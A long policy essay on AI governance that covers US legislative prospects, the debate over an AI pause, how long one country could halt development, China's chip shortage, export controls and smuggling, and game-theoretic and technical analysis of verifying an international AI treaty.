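The Senate, the House and the president can each block a federal bill. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections, and warned against smothering American innovation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", Solender reported. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

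The prospects should improve somewhat in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Representatives from both parties are also starting a caucus on AI safety. But the new majority will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Compulsory testing and incident reports seem most likely to pass, since many companies already accept them and Trump has signed a voluntary accord that includes audits. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act will be much harder to pass, at least until something goes badly wrong. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, is more pessimistic, and wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek that he doubts Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

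### Would politics produce a bad pause?

Some people who worry about AI are relieved that the strictest proposals have not passed. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose such a pause, because of what politics would do to it:

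1. A pause could pass only with support from people who dislike AI for many different reasons, including jobs, electricity bills and the power of large companies. Most of these groups have more voters and bigger lobbies than the people worried about catastrophe.
2. When the negotiators have to drop something, they will therefore drop what matters most for safety, such as export controls or limits on the use of AI inside companies.
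3. A treaty takes years, but politicians want a victory before the next presidential primaries. They will pass a national pause and leave the international part for later.
4. Chips, money and researchers will then move abroad, and development will restart in places where democratic governments have less influence.

Leicht thinks conditions are now unusually favourable because democracies control most of the supply chain and several private companies compete at the frontier. He would start with transparency and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and use what the auditors learn to design narrower laws.

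Supporters of a pause reply that Leicht's scenario needs an odd balance of power, in which safety advocates are strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its contents. They also expect national-security officials to resist any pause that did not bind China, which would push the president towards negotiations. They add that a movement against AI is growing whether or not safety advocates join it, so the advocates may as well try to steer it. They also object that Leicht doesn't explain what the government should do under his alternative if an auditor finds that a model is too dangerous to exist. Leicht answers that the supporters' scenario needs an equally odd balance, in which security officials are strong enough to delay a popular law but not to kill it.

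Events since March partly support each side. The data-centre measures that have passed look much as Leicht feared. They are local and would do little to prevent a dangerous training run. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* also found the text of the Sanders bill less focused than its safety message. But the bill did include export controls, which would have banned the sale of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Leicht doubts that this would work once supply chains had time to move.

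He also predicted that moderates would distance themselves from the idea of a pause, citing Senator Elissa Slotkin as one who avoided Sanders's language. By December, Newsweek was reporting that Slotkin had called for an AI pause and a chip ban, and wanted a joint congressional committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946. Amodei said he would be open to a verifiable, "truly global" pause, but thought China was unlikely to join.

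Leicht's argument is strongest against a one-country ban on building data centres. It is weaker against a law that limited the largest training runs and took effect only when other countries adopted similar limits, because such a law could not leave international coordination for later. That condition would also give legislators less to boast about before an election, which may be why none of the main bills includes it.

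## Can one country enforce limits on developers abroad?

A single country can slow AI developers abroad, but probably can't stop them. The United States can do the most, because nearly all the best AI chips depend on American technology, wherever they are made. Other democracies mostly have to rely on foreign companies wanting to sell to their citizens.

Enforcement abroad matters because a common objection to domestic limits is that they only move research elsewhere. Developers might leave for a country with looser rules, or stay and obey while foreign rivals overtake them.

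A frontier developer would find it harder to leave a country than most software companies would. If it left the United States to escape a licensing law, it would still need tens of thousands of chips, and American officials could block their export to its new location. Researchers can move more easily and take their ideas with them. A smaller democracy has much less power over its developers. If Britain banned large training runs, a British laboratory could carry them out in a rented data centre in Texas.

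### How long could one country stop?

How soon rivals would overtake depends on how far behind they start. In early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. If American developers had stopped all work on better models on 3 December, and Chinese developers had kept improving theirs as fast as the frontier had been moving, the Chinese models would have caught up on 6 March 2027.

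The starting figure is uncertain. Raschka put Kimi's lag at only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. On a different index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that they were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. A halt meant to prevent cyberattacks could therefore last longer than one meant to preserve a general lead.

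A shortage of chips would slow the rivals down. Roughly,

length of halt = lead ÷ rivals' speed as a share of the frontier's usual speed

If training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year and better methods make each operation three times as useful every year, a developer with enough chips would gain a factor of about 13 a year. A rival that could get no more chips would still gain a factor of three. Because these gains multiply, their speeds are compared using logarithms, and the rival would progress at log 3 ÷ log 12.9, or 43%, of the first developer's speed. It would therefore need 216 days to close a 93-day gap. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, it would progress at 61% of the first developer's speed and need 152 days.

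| Lead at the start | Rivals keep up the usual speed | No more chips, methods improve 10× a year | No more chips, methods improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi in December) | 93 days | 152 days | 216 days |
| 4 months (2026 average) | 122 days | 199 days | 284 days |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 198 days | 323 days | 461 days |

The estimates could be too low, because American companies have unreleased models that are better than the ones on sale, and Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy during a halt. They could be too high if American researchers took their methods to China. Either way, the United States could probably stop alone for months, or a little over a year at best. A ten-year delay like the one in Plan A would need China's agreement.

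The objection is much weaker against licensing than against a halt. If officials take 30 days to review each model, the country's lead in released models shrinks by 30 days, but later reviews don't shrink it further as long as developers can work on the next model while they wait.

The value of a halt also depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A halt meant to keep terrorists from getting help from a model loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable one. Stopping the leading developers still helps if the danger is that a company loses control of a system far more advanced than today's, because their rivals need time to build such a system and have less reason to hurry.

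### How short of chips is China?

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count its cooling units, worked out how much power the chips inside could use, and combined this with Huawei's sales figures to estimate the site's computing power. Horinger probably has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much computing power.

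At an H100's usual working speed, Horinger would need about 336 days to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, while Colossus 2 would need 24 days.

The gap between the two sites is growing. By late November, Colossus 2 had reached the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which brings Horinger down to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow by about three-quarters, reaching the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The world's AI computing capacity will more than quadruple in the same period if it keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate given in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

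Comparing two buildings exaggerates China's overall shortage, because Chinese companies also use many smaller sites, chips bought from Nvidia, and computers rented abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, puts the whole American stock of AI compute at roughly six or seven times what Chinese firms will have available in 2027.

The shortage connects chip controls to domestic limits. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* also argues that an American pause would need Chinese restraint in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies oppose tighter controls because they expect them to speed up China's own chip industry and lose the chance to keep China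 dependent on American compute.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The basic tool is an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets limits on chip performance, and anyone sending a more powerful chip to a restricted country needs a licence. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for almost any American technology.

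Most AI chips never pass through the United States, so the government relies on the foreign direct product rule:

1. An American firm supplies a factory in Taiwan with machines or design software.
2. The factory uses them to make an advanced AI chip.
3. American law treats the chip as a product of American technology.
4. The seller needs an American licence to send it to China, even though no part of the sale takes place in America.

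Foreign factories obey American rules because they continue to need American machines, software and spare parts. Older controls on medicines and research grants lasted because of the same kind of dependence.

China could escape the rule by making its own chips, so the United States also tries to keep the best chipmaking machines out of the country. It can't easily do this alone, because ASML, which makes the lithography machines, is Dutch, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. In 2023, after American pressure, Japan restricted 23 types of equipment and the Netherlands restricted some older ASML machines. The United States could try to force its allies to go further, since their machines contain American parts, but this would strain alliances it needs for other purposes.

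### Foreign cloud services

A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of importing one. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" in the government's unit of chip performance, which works out at about 760 H100s. That is about 3% of the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. A data centre can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among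 linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some form of customer identification, the American government can't know how Chinese companies use the compute they rent or how they get round existing controls. The rule concerns companies that rent hundreds of chips, so it poses very little threat to ordinary users' privacy.

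It is also a published rule that applies to everyone in the same position, unlike the Commerce Department's letter about Fable. It took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January to comment. But the department also claimed that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. Morrison Foerster considers this claim contestable, and companies could hardly have planned for an interpretation that officials announced afterwards.

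### Conditions on selling to Europe

The EU can regulate foreign developers that want access to its market, because the AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. The Act's copyright duties also apply to training that took place outside the EU, so EU rules can affect what data a company in California collects.

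A company may find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere than to build a separate European product. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. It works best when a rule covers something a company can do only once, such as testing a model before release, and less well when the company can easily exclude Europeans. In 2024 Meta released models that could process images but withheld them from the EU, citing unclear regulation.

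Market access gives the EU little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe. The Commission could demand that the company withdraw the model, but it would struggle to collect a fine, and Europeans could still download copies from servers abroad. The Dutch government's controls on ASML's exports may affect Chinese AI more than the AI Act does.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

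American chip policy has changed direction several times, particularly since 2025.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on sending advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that cover chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the old ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and many more Chinese firms on the Entity List | Tighter |
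| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide for chips and some model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Government agrees to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
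| September 2025 | Restrictions on listed firms extend to companies they own at least half of | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Government suspends the ownership rule for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Rule on foreign cloud services, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Defence bill with three sets of chip controls | Tighter, if it passes |

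Officials suspended the ownership rule as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Export controls are useful in negotiations, but a control that the president may trade away is a poor basis for safety policy. The revenue shares create a further conflict, because the government earns money from sales it considers risky enough to need a licence.

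Congress now wants more say over chip exports. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the export controls have support from both parties and are on course to pass within days. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to rival countries, much as it can with arms sales, and the Match Act aimed to make allies' controls on chipmaking machines as strict as American ones.

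### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they would have more computing power than Horinger. In November 2026 Fortune mentioned a $2.5 billion smuggling scandal. At $40,000 each, that would pay for about 62,500 H100s.

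The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that was one of Nvidia's bigger customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that American investigators have spent more than a year examining whether the company diverted advanced chips to China, and that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

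On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. Listing a company requires much less proof than convicting it of a crime, so officials can act before more chips disappear, but a company can lose its suppliers without a trial.

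Four departments had reportedly wanted the listing for months before it happened. A committee of departments decides who goes on the list, and a majority is enough to add a company (Federal Register, 2024). But the Commerce Department chairs the committee, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "commerce has the pen". According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted officials, and delayed the listing despite pressure from Bessent and others.

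The evidence does not prove that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, but it suggests that enforcement failed partly because officials were unwilling to act, which better tracking hardware would not fix. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

### Who gains and who loses?

Nvidia loses sales in China but has had plenty of other customers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold no H20 chips in China and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its data-centre compute revenue was still $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. The lost sales would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakened.

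Huawei gains customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but it can't yet make enough chips for them all. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling AI chips abroad. So for now, American chipmakers face little Chinese competition in other countries.

Allies bear costs without getting much say. Dutch and Japanese equipment makers lose Chinese orders. Under the November rule, suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips will be diverted. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, and governments in the affected countries may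 reasonably suspect that the rule protects American business as well as security.

American cloud companies benefit from that exemption but lose Chinese customers. They can keep running Chinese open-weight models for their other customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping these models spread around the world. Chip controls do nothing to prevent this.

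### Have the controls worked?

The controls have clearly limited China's supply of compute. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think the controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories improve, but by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing with each gigabyte as Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

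The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold gap. CFR's warning about imports is more persuasive. CFR estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Allowing those sales could therefore undo years of controls.

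The effect on Chinese models is much less clear. Chinese developers are about three months behind despite having several times less compute. They may have made up the difference with efficient methods, rented or smuggled chips, and training data from American models. Without the controls, they might have been level or ahead. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, because a country with few chips can train a good model but lack the compute to run it for as many people or use it for as much research.

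There is also evidence that China is replacing American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and others about Huawei's hardware. Most developers would probably still choose Nvidia if they could. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

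The controls are only one cause of this substitution, since the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and has itself discouraged companies from buying American chips. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) says he thinks controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. He wants the US government to combine narrow restrictions with investment at home.

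Rhodium Group's two scenarios help show what the disagreement depends on. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the US government stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures are the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
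|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If American policy has no effect on how fast Chinese factories grow, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead in either column. But Huang's side argues that the controls cause the growth. In the extreme case, a deal would lead to slow factory growth and strict controls to fast growth, and the ratio in 2030 would be 5 either way. Even then, the controls would have produced a much larger gap in 2027. They make most sense for someone who expects the most dangerous period to come soon and would use the time to make AI safer.

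Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy between the two more likely, because the president fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

### China's own export controls

China is also building a system to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), another ChinaTalk article, says companies have to register exports of these technologies in advance until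 the ministry publishes a final list.

The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers simplified licensing for future open-source exports. But those exports would still need a licence, so Beijing could gain the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing its next open-weight model.

If China's most capable models were no longer available to download, American limits on release would be easier to sustain. The best downloadable model might then be Amazon's Ergo, which is nearly twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi, and the United States could restrict an American open-weight model under its own laws. But Chinese companies and officials could keep using China's most capable models at home, where American and European regulators have no power to inspect them.

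## Could rival states agree on limits and check them?

American officials can't inspect a Chinese data centre unless China lets them in, and China would want the same access in return, so inspections would require an agreement. Whether two rivals would keep one depends on how much each could gain by cheating and how likely the other is to notice in time.

### Why rivals might hold back together

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to limit the training of very advanced AI or to race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the state choosing.

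| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 7 | 4 |

Each state does best if both hold back. Racing alone is worth only 7, perhaps because its leaders fear losing control of what they build. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

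10*q* > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Two governments that trusted each other less than that would race even though neither wanted to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections could prevent the race without any punishment by raising each side's trust in the other above that level.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 14. A state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because 14 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 4, when they could have had 10 by both holding back. The agreement needs a penalty for cheating as well as trust, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

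Whether the two states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game may depend on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 15 if all goes well and −25 if the winner loses control of its AI. If leaders put the risk of losing control at *d*, racing alone is worth 15 − 40*d*, which is 14 when *d* is 2.5% and 7 when *d* is 20%. Above 12.5%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, because racing alone is then worth less to each state than mutual restraint. The figures are invented, but they suggest that good evidence about the danger could help an agreement as much as diplomacy does.

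Export controls and other pressure from one side can make racing less rewarding for a rival. They can't assure the rival that the country applying the pressure will hold back too, and may suggest that it won't.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Let *G* be what a state gains from cheating if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if its rival finds out, and *p* the chance that this happens. Assume that a state does not keep the gain if its rival finds out. Cheating is then a bad bet when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

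*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a successful cheat gets 14 instead of 10, so *G* is 4. If the rival finds out, it starts racing again and both states get 4, so *L* is 6. Detection has to be more than 40% likely. Sanctions that took another 4 from the cheat would lower this threshold to 29%. But if winning the race were worth 40, *G* would be 30, and detection would have to be more than 83% likely, or 75% with the sanctions. An agreement is therefore hardest to protect when leaders believe that a lead in AI would be decisive.

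Inspectors also have to detect cheating early, because a state whose secret project has already succeeded may be too powerful to punish. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72% chance of finding a year-long project before it finishes. If better AI shortens the project to three months, the chance falls to 27%, which in this example is too low to deter cheating even with the sanctions.

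A government could in theory make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, but this is risky because inspectors will sometimes suspect an innocent country. A very harsh penalty imposed by mistake could start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Two designs for an agreement

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another, starting with a regulator in each country. The other three are international:

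- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write common safety standards, check large AI projects against them and help members share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.
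- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites.

The scheme relies on the promise of chips to keep countries in it. Belfield argues that countries can't just stockpile chips, because new ones make them obsolete within a few years. Many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He admits that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent the restrictions. He also admits that people might call the scheme unfair for the same reason as the nuclear treaty, which lets a few states keep a dangerous technology and denies it to the rest.

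In 2024, Belfield thought the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. That would make the agency easier to set up but leave out the rival whose restraint matters most. The offer of chips may also have become less attractive to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own.

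Other proposals start with the two superpowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A far more detailed one comes from four researchers at MIRI: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the articles of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council on which each had a veto. Its main rules are:

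- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times that amount.
- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- People may keep using existing models, but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site.
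- Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or AI chips more efficient, is restricted.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

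| Proposal | What members give up | What holdouts face |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Some control over their own safety rules, some secrecy about large data centres, and freedom to sell chips to anyone | No large imports of advanced chips until they meet the standards |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Separate frontier projects run by one country or company | Exclusion from the shared project, perhaps until a later deal |
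| MIRI draft, for the United States | Its lead in AI, and much of what investors expect its AI companies to earn | No AI chips or chipmaking machines, then sanctions and visa bans, and sabotage as a last resort |
| MIRI draft, for China | The chance to overtake, progress on its own chips, and the secrecy of its data centres | The same |

Holdouts matter because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to an agreement. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

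The draft's provision for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice has a serious weakness. The executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Texas. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a better voting rule may not be enough.

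### How would each side check?

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners report and that nobody has a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could do both for projects that use thousands of chips for months. In principle, each layer could work alone, and several together would cover one another's weak points. Scher and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimate when these checks would be ready.

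| Layer | What it does | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report cheating | Depends on how loyal the staff are | Under a year |
| Interviews | Let foreign inspectors question AI staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well | Under a year |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | In use |
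| Sensors beside the chips | Compare electricity use with the work the owner declared | Needs trusted computers to repeat part of the work | Still needs research |
| Taps on the network | Record the data that chips send one another | The best versions need redesigned equipment | Still needs research |
| Security features in the chips | Keep a record of what each chip has done | The chip's maker or owner might tamper with it | Two to five years, plus time to install |

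**Satellite and power data.** Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellite monitoring might be enough for an agreement that stopped training runs from getting any larger, but not for one with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than seven years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, but it could pass MIRI's limit in about three days.

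Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Finding existing chips is harder, because each government would have to search its own territory and its rivals may suspect it of leaving some out. Sales records, tax documents and interviews with data-centre builders could help.

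**Inspectors on site.** Scher and colleagues think that, with today's technology, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. Governments already station inspectors on site in other industries. The United States, for instance, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Inspectors could also have owners connect their chips with cables that are fast enough for running a finished model but too slow for training a large one with current methods.

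Engineers working on a secret training run could expose it, and some may be frightened enough of what they are building to do so. MIRI's draft would offer these whistleblowers and their families asylum. Relying on whistleblowers needs no new technology, but a government could choose staff it trusted and stop their families from leaving the country. A small, loyal team would be less likely to expose the cheating than a large one, and AI that can do engineers' work makes small teams more capable.

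Inspectors could check what chips are doing by repeating a small part of a declared training run, as in Shavit's 2023 design, then using power readings to see whether the declared work accounts for everything the site did. The comparison has to be very precise, because on a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error could hide 1,000 of them, which could pass MIRI's limit in 29 days. Kimpson's 2026 experiment with a current sensor was accurate, but it covered only one chip. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the verification layers that rely on hardware until research has made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a timeline of one to four years for a different approach, in which an AI system examines a developer's secrets and reveals only whether the developer has followed the rules.

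These checks are better at detecting new training than dangerous uses of existing models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence, which made this gap tolerable. The gap is less tolerable now because AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

If the six layers worked independently and each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. The only layers nearly ready are the three that rely on people, and their combined chance would be 66%. That is enough for the basic example above but not for the one in which winning is worth 40. The real figure is probably lower, because a secret project staffed by loyal soldiers would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

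Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They recommend monitoring only very large computing projects, and requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses the verification equipment to shut chips down. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is much lower and would cover university laboratories and small companies.

### What nuclear inspectors have achieved

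The IAEA is the usual model for inspecting AI. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and its inspectors helped confirm that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

There have been serious failures too, for different reasons:

- **Iraq** worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. They had little power to look elsewhere. After the Gulf War in 1991 revealed the programme, the IAEA drew up stronger rules for finding undeclared material.
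- **North Korea** gave a false account of its plutonium, and inspectors noticed in 1992. It refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- **India, Pakistan and Israel** never joined the treaty, and built bombs without breaking it.

In Iraq, the probability of detection (*p*) was too low. In North Korea, detection worked, but the penalty (*L*) was too small because no other country was willing to impose one that would stop the programme. Better sensors in AI data centres would help with a case like Iraq but not with one like North Korea.

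Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison between the IAEA and an AI agency. The first is that the IAEA has failed, and he replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The second is that software is intangible, and he replies that training it takes huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. The third is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger but do not agree about AI. He expects safety tests to supply the evidence, which seems optimistic, since governments can see the same results and still disagree about what future models will do.

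Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Enriching uranium leaves traces that they can pick up on a cotton swab, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before. The IAEA also knows roughly how much material a bomb takes, about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and plans its visits to notice a loss of that size in time. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and the amount falls every year. Nuclear inspectors also had time to learn, as the IAEA's model agreement for thorough inspections came 13 years after its founding in 1957.

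### What is different about democracies?

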